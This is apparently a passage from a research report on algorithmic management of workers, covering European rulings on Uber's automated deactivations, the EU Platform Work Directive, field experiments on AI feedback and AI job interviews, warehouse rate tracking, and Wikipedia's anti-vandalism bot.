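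Free choice is the harder assumption to defend in gig work. If the 60 jobs with human managers disappeared, workers would have to choose between an AI manager and no job. Employers could then fill the other 40 jobs at the ordinary wage, as long as enough workers preferred that to having no work. Workers would dislike the AI just as much, but their pay would no longer reflect it. An employer that set pay individually could also offer each reluctant worker just enough to accept, and nothing extra to those who did not mind or had no alternative.

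Many gig workers have some choice about doing platform work, but not all do. Kowalik, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026), in *Entry Motivations Shape Preferences for Social Protection Among Platform Workers*, ran a choice experiment with about 800 taxi, cleaning and delivery workers in Germany, Italy and Poland. They compared how much pay workers would give up for sick pay and paid holidays, depending on whether economic need had pushed them into platform work or advantages such as flexibility had attracted them. A similar experiment on AI managers would need to separate the same two groups.

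## Court rulings and laws on automated dismissal

Courts and regulators can make a company reveal how it closed a worker's account, which workers can rarely find out on their own. Their findings in Europe support some of the complaints about the lack of appeals. In 2023 an Amsterdam court held that Uber had dismissed three drivers without showing that its staff had really reviewed their cases, and in 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million over automated deactivations. A new EU directive allows only a person to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, but four of the 27 member states met the deadline for adopting it into national law. Lawsuits are weaker evidence of whether workers object to software itself, because European law gives people special rights against automated decisions, so a driver with any grievance has a reason to complain about automation.

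### The drivers who sued in Amsterdam

The drivers relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows some exceptions, but the company must then provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

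The non-profit Worker Info Exchange supported three cases by members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union and a driver in Portugal. Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Six others wanted data from Uber, and three wanted data from Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent.

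The four dismissed drivers lost at first. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court accepted in March 2021 that this was meaningful human intervention. In the Ola case, the same court ordered the company to explain a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

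### When human review counts

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four dismissed drivers. It found that the review by Uber's remote team in Kraków was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how qualified the reviewers were or how they had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the three drivers for their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court also had no examples of staff talking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent.

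The remaining driver lost. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, so the court thought it plausible that a person had really taken part in the decision. Uber's message to this driver also described the alleged misconduct, while its messages to the other three lacked specific details.

BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A company therefore cannot satisfy the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

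The ruling is narrower than the union's phrase "robo-firing" suggests. The court found that Uber had failed to prove a real review, but it did not find that nobody had looked at the cases. It ruled on Uber's procedure and did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Uber said that the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020, and that it was disappointed the court did not recognise its "robust processes".

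Across the three cases, the court treated five kinds of decision as automated: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring the probability of fraud, and closing accounts over suspected fraud. One fare makes little difference to a driver, but the court reasoned that Uber's pricing system applied to every passenger and so determined the driver's income. Workers may therefore be able to challenge a system that harms them gradually, even if each decision has little effect.

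### What the companies had to reveal

The court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the rough weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, which draws heavily on the claimants' account, says Ola also had to provide information about its earnings profiles and fraud scores.

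Both companies objected that this would expose trade secrets and help people evade their fraud checks. The second concern is reasonable, since some drivers on forums described engineering no-show fees. But *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, explains that the court considered a complete refusal disproportionate because the companies could have given partial information. Uber later told one driver that it had compared the number of rides that earned him a cancellation fee with the number he had completed, and a Dutch court accepted this explanation for the time being. Such an explanation gives a driver something to dispute without necessarily revealing the threshold that triggers an investigation.

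Two other drivers who had won a right to an explanation got much less. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber gave them more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the automated part of the decision. In October 2023 the district court ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding information to protect its business model.

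Metikoš also points out a weakness in the ruling, which limits the right to an explanation under Article 15 to fully automated decisions. The Austrian regulator had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch interpretation, a company that adds a real human reviewer no longer has to explain its algorithm under this rule, even if the decision relied mostly on the algorithm. This was the case for the driver whom Uber had interviewed.

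### The 2026 fine

The fine began with a separate complaint, which a French human rights association filed in 2020 with France's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says that software alone temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low passenger ratings, and permanently closed some accounts over low ratings. The cases date from 2018 to 2022.

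Uber disputes part of this. In the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes the company calling the fine disproportionate. Uber said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and covers only one year, so it doesn't show how many drivers the case involved. Uber said it would appeal, and a court may still reduce or overturn the fine.

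The regulators found that there had been no review, so they did not have to decide, as the Amsterdam judges did, whether a review was good enough.

Some cases concern how a rule treats workers rather than who applies it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts, even if they were ill or on strike. A human scheduler who ignored the reasons for an absence would have treated the riders no better.

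### How many deactivations were mistakes?

In the Texas survey by Human Rights Watch, nearly half of the 40 deactivated workers said the platform had eventually cleared them, which gives a rough idea of how often platforms reverse their decisions. A third of the 40 had received no explanation, and over a third could not work out how to appeal.

Favor, a Texas delivery company, closed Lucy M.'s account in November 2020 for allegedly failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data and got her account back a week later, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent. Shipt told Sandra C., one of its delivery workers, that more than 10% of her deliveries were late, but her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the required online course because that seemed easier than appealing, but Shipt deactivated her, claiming she had not completed it.

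The survey cannot establish an error rate for the industry. Its organisers paid a driver in each of three cities to recruit others through social media and at places such as restaurants and airports. Between December 2022 and March 2023, 476 people answered at least one question, and the researchers kept 127 after removing ineligible, fraudulent and outlying responses. Even if the sample had been random, 19 cleared workers out of 40 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 32% to 63%.

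The bias could go either way. Recruiters who look for drivers at an airport will mostly find people who still have accounts, including those a platform has reinstated, and will miss many it dismissed for good. This would overstate the share of cleared workers. But innocent workers who never managed to appeal count as not cleared, which would understate the share of mistakes.

The survey also does not show that software made the mistakes. The report's figures are for deactivations in general, and workers would rarely know whether a person had been involved. Human Rights Watch's press release nevertheless refers to workers who had been "automatically fired", and Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for the organisation, write of deactivation "by an algorithm". The survey results do support the complaint that appeals are confusing and slow, and they also show that some appeals succeed.

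### What the EU directive requires

The Platform Work Directive, which EU governments adopted in October 2024, presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its main rules on algorithms also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor or make decisions about them, and must consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. They must also regularly assess how the systems affect people, using staff with the training and authority to overrule the systems' decisions. The directive covers only platform work, and the EU has separate plans for other workplaces.

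On dismissal, the directive goes further than the GDPR did in Amsterdam:

| | GDPR, as the Amsterdam court applied it | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Software may not decide alone, with some exceptions | A person must decide |
| Explanation | Only for fully automated decisions | Also for decisions that software supports |
| Human review | A reviewer must be able to change the decision | The platform must also reply in writing within two weeks |

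The second row closes the gap that Metikoš identified, because a platform can no longer avoid explaining its software by adding a human reviewer.

The directive also limits the data that platforms can use. They may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state (Haász, 2026), process private conversations, or collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work.

Of these rights, having a person review a suspension before it takes effect might matter most. Helene, the French driver whom Uber suspended over a seat belt, got her account back after four hours, so a written reply within two weeks would have been little use to her. A person who asked for a photograph before suspending her could have prevented the loss. But the directive does not guarantee that the reviewer will ask, and someone who approves hundreds of suspensions a day might not.

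### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The next day, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four had missed the deadline. Haász lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three, without Lithuania.

According to Haász, about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law, and France's labour minister had said the country would be late. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay on a whistleblower directive. Until the national laws are in place, dismissed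 drivers in most of the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and existing employment law.

The directive was adopted despite opposition. According to Thoughts of European's blog post *Zero for 27* (2026), no government voted against it, and only Germany abstained, because its coalition was divided. In public, platforms have mostly argued about flexibility. When Human Rights Watch sent questions to seven companies in 2025, Lyft replied that app-based work fits around people's other commitments in ways that conventional jobs do not. This is a serious argument about employment status, but platforms can give drivers a proper hearing without setting their hours.

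If a person must approve every suspension, platforms have to pay trained staff to be on duty all night in case, for example, a passenger reports an assault at 3 a.m. Software can block the driver immediately without that staff. A large company can afford the staffing more easily than a new competitor.

### Would workers accept a human decision?

The claimants in these cases are unlikely to be typical. A union and a non-profit supported the Amsterdam drivers, and Digital Freedom Fund helped pay for the litigation, according to its *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”*. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* (2023) describes the cases as strategic litigation, which aims to establish a principle as well as to help the claimants. Drivers who got their accounts back within a week, or who committed fraud, have little reason to spend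 years in court.

The legal claims are also weak evidence of what the drivers objected to. If two careless employees had dismissed them without software, Article 22 would not have applied, however unfair the decision. Their lawyers therefore had to argue that the decisions were automated, even if the drivers cared more about losing their income.

Because adoption of the directive has been slow, researchers could follow drivers for the same platform in Estonia and in neighbouring Latvia, which missed the deadline, and compare how many appeal, how many leave and how fair they consider the company. But Estonian drivers will gain information, a stronger claim to employment and a human decision-maker at about the same time. If they become more content, researchers will not know from this comparison whether the drivers wanted a person in charge or just a better hearing.

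## Warehouses, call centres and offices

Employees with contracts, colleagues and human supervisors share several of gig workers' complaints about software, including secrecy, close monitoring and feeling like a number. Some also react to the use of AI itself. In one call centre, new staff collected 5.4% less money when they believed an AI had written their feedback, whether or not it had. But in another experiment, warehouse workers considered an algorithm that assigned their tasks fairer than a person who did so. European surveys link software monitoring with strain, but the harm varies so much between countries that local working conditions probably matter more than the software.

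### How common it is

The highest estimates come from managers rather than workers. For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% reported at least one kind, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more.

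These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes tools that track working time and software that only collects data, so a firm with only an electronic time clock could qualify. Tools for evaluating, rewarding or punishing workers are less common. In the four European countries, an average of 69% of managers reported software that instructs workers and 67% reported software that monitors them, but only 35% reported software that evaluates them. Across all six countries, 23% had tools for rewarding good performance and 14% had tools for punishing poor performance.

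Employees report much less algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that in a 2024 survey 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one determined their hours. Both surveys could be right. If 79 out of 100 equally large firms each used such software on a quarter of their staff, only about 20% of employees would be subject to it. Employees may also be unaware of some of the software their managers use.

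A Eurobarometer poll from October 2026 covered small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of them used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. The article also reports that 36% of all the companies interviewed used these tools to monitor performance, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives this as a share of the companies that already had the tools. The second version must be correct, because the same list puts customer service at 47%, which is more than the 42% that used the tools for any purpose. So only about 15% of all the companies monitored performance this way.

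In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. These figures may overstate human control, since the Amsterdam appeal judges found that Uber's human reviewers might be doing little more than approving what the software suggested. Among employers, 49% did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff.

Managers in the OECD survey were similarly divided. Sixty percent said the tools improved their decisions, yet nearly two-thirds of those whose firms used them saw at least one problem. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), followed by difficulty in following the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health (27% each). Gig workers make much the same complaints. Among managers whose firms had no such tools, cost was the main reason for not adopting them,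 and staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States. Workers' reluctance may therefore already be slowing the spread of AI managers, although this evidence comes from managers rather than their staff.

### Feedback from an AI in a call centre

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 new employees at a large financial company in Asia who telephoned borrowers whose payments were more than 15 days late. For a month, each employee made 100 calls a day, and either an AI or one of six experienced managers checked five of those calls. The next day, the employee received an email that quoted the mistakes and suggested better wording.

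The company randomly decided whether the AI or a manager wrote each employee's feedback, and which of the two the emails named as the source, so about half of the employees were misinformed. The managers did not know which label their feedback would carry, and company policy forbade employees from comparing feedback. The table shows how much the average employee in each group collected per day in local currency, calculated from the published averages. Before the experiment, the average was 9,540, or about $1,360.

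| Who wrote the feedback | Employees told "AI" | Employees told "a manager" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Human manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

The AI gave more useful feedback. It found about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for the managers, and made more suggestions for correcting each one. Employees who received AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received feedback from managers. But employees who believed that the AI had written their feedback collected 5.4% less than those who believed that a manager had, and the loss was similar whether the AI or a manager had actually written it. Since pay, workload and the format of the emails were the same, this is aversion to AI in nearly the strict sense, among people doing a real job.

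The loss looks larger when compared with how much employees improved during the month. Employees who received a manager's feedback raised their daily collections by about 910 if they knew it came from a manager, but by only 380 if they thought it came from the AI. Of the errors that the AI found in the first week, employees stopped making about 14 by the fourth week if they knew the AI had found them, compared with about 18 if they thought a manager had.

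On these figures, a company that replaced its managers' feedback with the AI's would collect 13.3% more if it did so secretly but only 6.9% more if it did so openly, which gives it an incentive to conceal the AI. Tong and colleagues recommend that companies instead tell employees what the AI is for and how they will benefit, but none of the four groups received such an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work.

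A survey of the employees suggested two reasons for the loss. Those who believed the AI had written their feedback trusted its quality less, and they worried more that AI would replace them. The first reason resembles algorithm aversion, since they undervalued feedback that was in fact better. New employees who learn that software can evaluate their calls might also reasonably wonder how soon it will take over making them. This second reason is harder to classify because job security is one of the terms of work, but a human manager's feedback would not have provoked the worry.

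The loss was smaller among employees who had been at the company longer. The researchers suggest that experienced staff have contacts who protect them, and that companies could give AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, and the oldest employee was 22, so the result may not extend to someone with ten years' experience. Such a person might resent correction by software more than a trainee would.

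The AI also had little authority, because the human resources department controlled promotions and dismissals. Its emails were closer to advice than to orders. The system was primitive by current standards. It transcribed calls and compared them with stored examples of good practice, and employees could not ask it to explain its criticism. A modern language model could explain why a sentence had gone wrong, which might increase employees' trust in its feedback but would do little to reduce their fear of being replaced.

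This result is compatible with the Mechanical Turk experiment by Dong and colleagues, which was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The call-centre study was more likely to detect a small effect because it averaged each person's collections over a month. It also studied full-time employees on probation, who had more to fear from a bad evaluation than the Mechanical Turk workers, who stood to lose $1.30.

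### Assigning tasks and criticising work

In a field experiment by Bai and colleagues (2020), warehouse workers considered task assignment fairer when an algorithm did it than when a person did. Tong and colleagues cite this research as evidence that AI task assignment can also make warehouse employees more efficient.

The two results differ in direction, perhaps because the software did different jobs. In the warehouse it assigned tasks, while in the call centre it told employees what they had done wrong. A person who assigns tasks can save the easy ones for friends, and workers who suspect this have a reason to prefer an algorithm. The call-centre managers had little opportunity for such favouritism, because the emails did not name them and all employees had similar lists of customers. Judging how someone persuaded a reluctant borrower also seems to require an understanding of people, and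 workers may doubt that software has it.

The jobs at risk also differ. Software that assigns tasks replaces the person who used to assign them, while software that analyses conversations looks like a step towards replacing call-centre workers.

The same contrast appeared earlier in Lee's 2016 scenarios, where participants objected far more to an algorithm that evaluated call-centre staff than to one that assigned factory work. The experiments with real employees suggest that workers do react worse to algorithmic evaluation than to algorithmic task assignment, although a 5.4% fall in collections is much less dramatic than the gap in the participants' ratings.

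Schlund and Zitek's imagined call centre is a poorer match. Their participants minded an algorithm no more than a person if it analysed calls only to help them improve, but the real employees reacted to an AI that was used for the same purpose. These employees were on probation, so they may have assumed that the feedback would affect whether they kept their jobs.

### Hourly targets at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses combine software with human supervisors. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. They had also followed three online communities of workers since September 2020.

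The main measure of workers' performance is their "rate", the number of items they handle in an hour. According to the forums, new pickers, who fetch items for orders, had to handle more than 200 an hour. At busy times the target rose to 420, or one item about every nine seconds. Those who fell short could be disciplined or dismissed. Workers scanned their badges to log in, then scanned each item and shelf, so the system could calculate how long they took between items. Managers could watch each person's progress on a laptop.

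Amazon did not always explain its tracking to workers at the start. One worker learned about it in the first week, when managers mentioned how many packages the worker had done. The worker wondered how they knew but preferred to search online rather than ask. Others wrongly guessed that machines recorded everything. The system tracked "direct" jobs such as picking and packing, but could not track "indirect" ones such as restocking stations or clearing away empty containers.

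Warehouse workers sometimes have someone who can correct such a gap in the record, which drivers rarely do. One woman asked her manager why managers had stopped scanning her badge when she moved from picking to delivering empty containers, and learned that they now entered her work by hand. Another worker, who trained new staff, had to enter a code so that the computer would not count the time as idle. A driver who turned down a passenger for safety reasons in 2015 had no such code.

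Even with a supervisor, the workers had other complaints, such as struggling with the targets and feeling that the company treated them as numbers. This suggests that much of gig workers' resentment is about how companies use measurements, and would remain if a human boss enforced the same targets. But the study did not include a warehouse where people set and checked the targets without software, so it cannot show how much the software adds to these complaints.

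Like some drivers, the workers used what they called "tricks" to cope with the tracking. Cheon and Erickson found that most of the tricks they heard about also suited managers, because the tricks kept productivity high. They compare them with the games played by the factory workers Burawoy studied, and distinguish tricks that mix consent with resistance, actively or passively, from resistance without consent. Workers had a reason to mention only harmless tricks, and the researchers expected that some had kept other tricks secret so that the company would not put a stop to them.

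The interviewees may not be typical. They came from online communities, and 13 of the 16 were in their twenties. Many people contacted refused to talk. Some suspected that the researcher worked for Amazon, while others mentioned a confidentiality agreement or said they were too exhausted. The exhausted workers might have had the most to say about the targets.

### Variable pay for employees

Unpredictable pay is one of drivers' main complaints. Employees on a fixed hourly wage avoid this problem, but some software could change that. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes an audit of 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers. The audit identified 20 whose products were highly likely to support "surveillance pay", in which software uses detailed data about workers to set pay bands or calculate individual wages. Five of the 20 made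 products for customer service and four for health care, while nine sold to several industries.

Sixteen of the 20 companies linked their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most products did not let workers see the data or reasoning behind their pay, and only a few had a built-in way to challenge a decision. Gig drivers object to the same terms, but here they apply to workers with ordinary employment contracts.

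The audit examined what the products could do, not how employers used them. A hospital might buy the software for scheduling and never connect it to pay. The 20 vendors also made up only 4% of those examined, and the organisation was arguing for a ban on the practice. Its findings are a warning that gig-style pay could spread, but they do not show how many employees already have it or how they react.

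In one of its examples, workers did lose pay. A company put AI cameras in delivery vans to assess drivers' safety, and some drivers missed out on a bonus because the system penalised them when other cars cut them off. A supervisor who watched the footage might have noticed whose fault it was, so the drivers had grounds to object both to the software's assessment and to the company's failure to check it.

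### Monitoring and strain in Europe

According to Eurofound, employees whose work involves algorithmic management report higher demands of almost every kind, especially a heavier workload, more time pressure and greater emotional demands. They also generally report more job strain, meaning that the job's demands exceed resources such as autonomy and support. Strain was most strongly linked to automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and least to automated task allocation. The difference between allocation and monitoring fits YouGov's poll, in which American workers were more willing to let AI assign their tasks than to let it monitor them.

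Software monitoring seemed to make high-strain jobs slightly worse. Monitored employees in these jobs were more exhausted, had more conflict between work and family, and were less engaged than either the strain or the monitoring alone would predict. Automated scheduling did not worsen the effects of strain. If anything, it slightly softened them, perhaps because some employees gained more regular hours or could swap shifts more easily.

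Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used a different survey, run by the European Commission's research centre in all 27 member states. They found that algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The links with less discretion and more intense work were strongest where software directed how people did a task or how fast they worked. This is compatible with Eurofound's result, since a program that assigns the next job leaves workers more freedom than one that dictates every step. Workers subject to several algorithmic management practices at once tended to fare worse.

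These surveys cannot establish that software caused the strain. The software is most common in finance, information and communications, and transport, where some jobs may have been stressful before. Employers that already want people to work faster are also more likely to buy monitoring software. The surveys also do not compare software with a human supervisor who watches just as closely.

Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, analysed the same 27-country survey and found that the harm to job quality occurred almost entirely in central and eastern Europe, while results in western countries were generally neutral. They attribute the difference to labour-market institutions, such as the rules and bargaining arrangements that limit what employers can do. This suggests that taking orders from a machine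 is not the main problem, since that would probably bother workers in Belgium about as much as workers in Bulgaria.

The comparison has weaknesses, because the two regions also differ in wages, industries and types of job, and employers more often monitor and standardise routine manual work. Strong institutions also do not prevent every problem. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024) surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% of workers experienced algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and greater concern about job security. Employers in these sectors can easily count what people do, so workers there could suffer even if the national average looked neutral.

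### Redesigning the software with workers

If the terms are the main problem, employees should object less to software they have helped to design. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) examined this for the OECD at three German manufacturers. Workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated management system that researchers could adjust to change both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works councils, which represent employees, then discussed how the system should operate.

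The participants agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the company's productivity gains and improved the workers' jobs. This is promising because it suggests that employers do not always have to choose between efficient software and tolerable work. However, the evidence for the outcome is the participants' opinion, and people who have just negotiated a compromise have a reason to think well of it. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, go further than this evidence when they write that consultation preserved the gains and improved job quality.

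A simulation also leaves out many of the difficulties of reaching such agreements. Nobody had to work under the agreed system for a year, and a manager can more easily concede a slower pace when no orders are late. The sample was small, with three companies in one industry and one country, and German works councils already have a legal say over technology that monitors staff. Firms willing to host an experiment on consultation may also have unusually good relations with their employees. Milanez calls for more participants, sectors and countries. A stronger test would install the agreed system in some randomly chosen departments and the employer's original version in others, then compare output, stress and resignations.

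Nearly two-thirds of managers in the OECD survey said their firms consulted workers or their representatives about the tools, but that could include firms that only announced the software a week before installing it. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue that this kind of consultation gives workers no real influence, and that workers should be able to negotiate over whether and how a company introduces a system.

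### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

The EU directive on platform work does not protect ordinary employees from management by software. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that other European laws leave gaps. The AI Act treats some AI systems used in employment as high-risk, but simpler software can fall outside its definition of AI. Data protection law limits what a company can do with personal information, but a system can comply with it and still set a target nobody can reach safely.

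The European Commission plans to address algorithmic management in a Quality Jobs Act. The European Parliament called for action in a resolution of 17 December 2025, and the Commission gave a non-committal answer the following March (Agence Europe, 2026). In July the Commission made the subject one of five priorities in a consultation of employers' organisations and trade unions (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the consultation ran until 28 September and the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

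By 30 November 2026, the Commission had still not adopted a proposal. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped it would adopt one in early December. The Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the text before it became law.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments before and during a system's use, ban intrusive surveillance and guarantee independent human review. They would also hold employers responsible for software they buy from others. Almost all of these measures would let employers keep using software to manage people, but under new rules. Italy has adopted the platform directive, which gives delivery riders there an explicit right to have a person decide on a dismissal. For now, Italian warehouse employees must rely on data protection law and ordinary employment law.

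## Hiring, courts, public offices and volunteer communities

Organisations also give software authority over people who don't work for them, such as job applicants, defendants, benefit claimants and Wikipedia's volunteers. Many people accept this if a person still makes the final decision. In a field experiment in the Philippines, 78% of job applicants given the choice picked an AI interviewer over a human one. In experiments on courts, even a brief review by a human judge made a procedure that used an algorithm seem about as fair as an ordinary court. But benefit claimants, who cannot take their claims elsewhere, are warier of AI than other people are.

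### A bot that overruled Wikipedia's volunteers

Volunteers write and edit Wikipedia, and some people vandalise it with spam, profanity or deliberate falsehoods. ClueBot, a program introduced in 2010, removes such edits automatically. *When Bots Evaluate Humans*, a study by Jason Thatcher and four colleagues published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026, examines how Wikipedia approved ClueBot. According to Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026), the researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders.

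Contributors pushed back when ClueBot judged and sometimes overruled their edits. Thatcher says many people find such systems uncomfortable because they are experts at a task and software suddenly has the authority to approve or reject their work. Contributors could not argue with the bot, but they could go to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do, and the committee went back to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time. Ride-hailing drivers cannot argue with the software either, and they have no such committee to go to.

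Some of the objections were probably about mistakes. ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but that figure does not measure how many good edits it removed. If 100 out of 2,000 edits were vandalism, and a bot removed 70 of those along with 1% of the 1,900 good ones, 19 of its 89 removals would be mistakes, which is more than a fifth. A volunteer whose careful work disappeared would have reason to complain whether a bot or a person had removed it.

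Wikipedia had dealt with bots in a similar way before. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) traces how one bot became part of the community and how people negotiated its operating rules. Volunteers also kept some powers for themselves. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and society, describes a case in which ClueBot NG, a later version of that bot, caught a vandal but a human administrator had to block the account.

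A study of one approval process can show how objections lead to changes in a system, because the debates took place in public. Like research on drivers' forums, it cannot show how many people objected. It also cannot establish that the objections lowered the error rate, because the developers might have improved the software anyway. Researchers cannot tell from the debates whether people were averse to the machine itself or objected to its terms. Human volunteers undo one another's edits too, so researchers would need to compare how people react when a person removes work and when a bot removes similar work.

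### Job interviews with an AI

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for large American and European firms. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

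The AI was a voice agent built on a large language model. It followed the same guide as the recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. It began by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision. After the interview, applicants took a language and reasoning test. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results to decide whether to offer the applicant a job. The table compares the two groups that had no choice of interviewer.

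| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Were still employed a month later | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were therefore about 12% more likely to receive an offer. All three differences are statistically significant. Only 15% of the company's recruiters who were surveyed had predicted more offers after AI interviews, while 36% had predicted fewer.

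The AI may have done better because it was more thorough. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the recruiters, who ended many more interviews early. But the recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and may have judged the AI's interviews more leniently than their own. Leniency alone would not explain why people who accepted an offer were also more likely to start the job if the AI had interviewed them (73% against 69%). The latest version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

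Most applicants showed little resentment. Those who answered a survey rated the two kinds of interview as similarly fair, although they found the AI less natural. Only 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. However, just 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and only 84 people reported discrimination. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it, and another 7% because the system failed. The offer rates in the table include these applicants, and the AI group's rate was still higher.

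The 78% who chose the AI may have done so for convenience, since they could do the interview whenever they liked, even immediately after the invitation. The AI also phoned applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, which may have encouraged some to pick it. But when a recruiter, rather than the AI, asked people who applied in person to choose, 69% still picked the AI. So did 65% of the survey respondents who had a choice and expected AI to affect them badly at work.

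Applicants may also have accepted the AI interviewer because a human would make the hiring decision, which gave those who doubted that software could recognise a good applicant less reason to object. That doubt was common in Lee's 2018 scenarios, in which an algorithm chose whom to interview. But the company told every applicant that a human would decide, so the experiment cannot show how much this mattered. Testing it would require another group of applicants who knew that the AI would decide. An AI interviewer also has power over someone for only 10 to 20 minutes, which may help explain why applicants tolerated it even though most Americans tell pollsters they would refuse an AI supervisor.

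Keeping people in charge of the decision also took time. Among successful remote applicants, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. Recruiters had to review conversations they had not taken part in, which cancelled out the time saved by faster scheduling.

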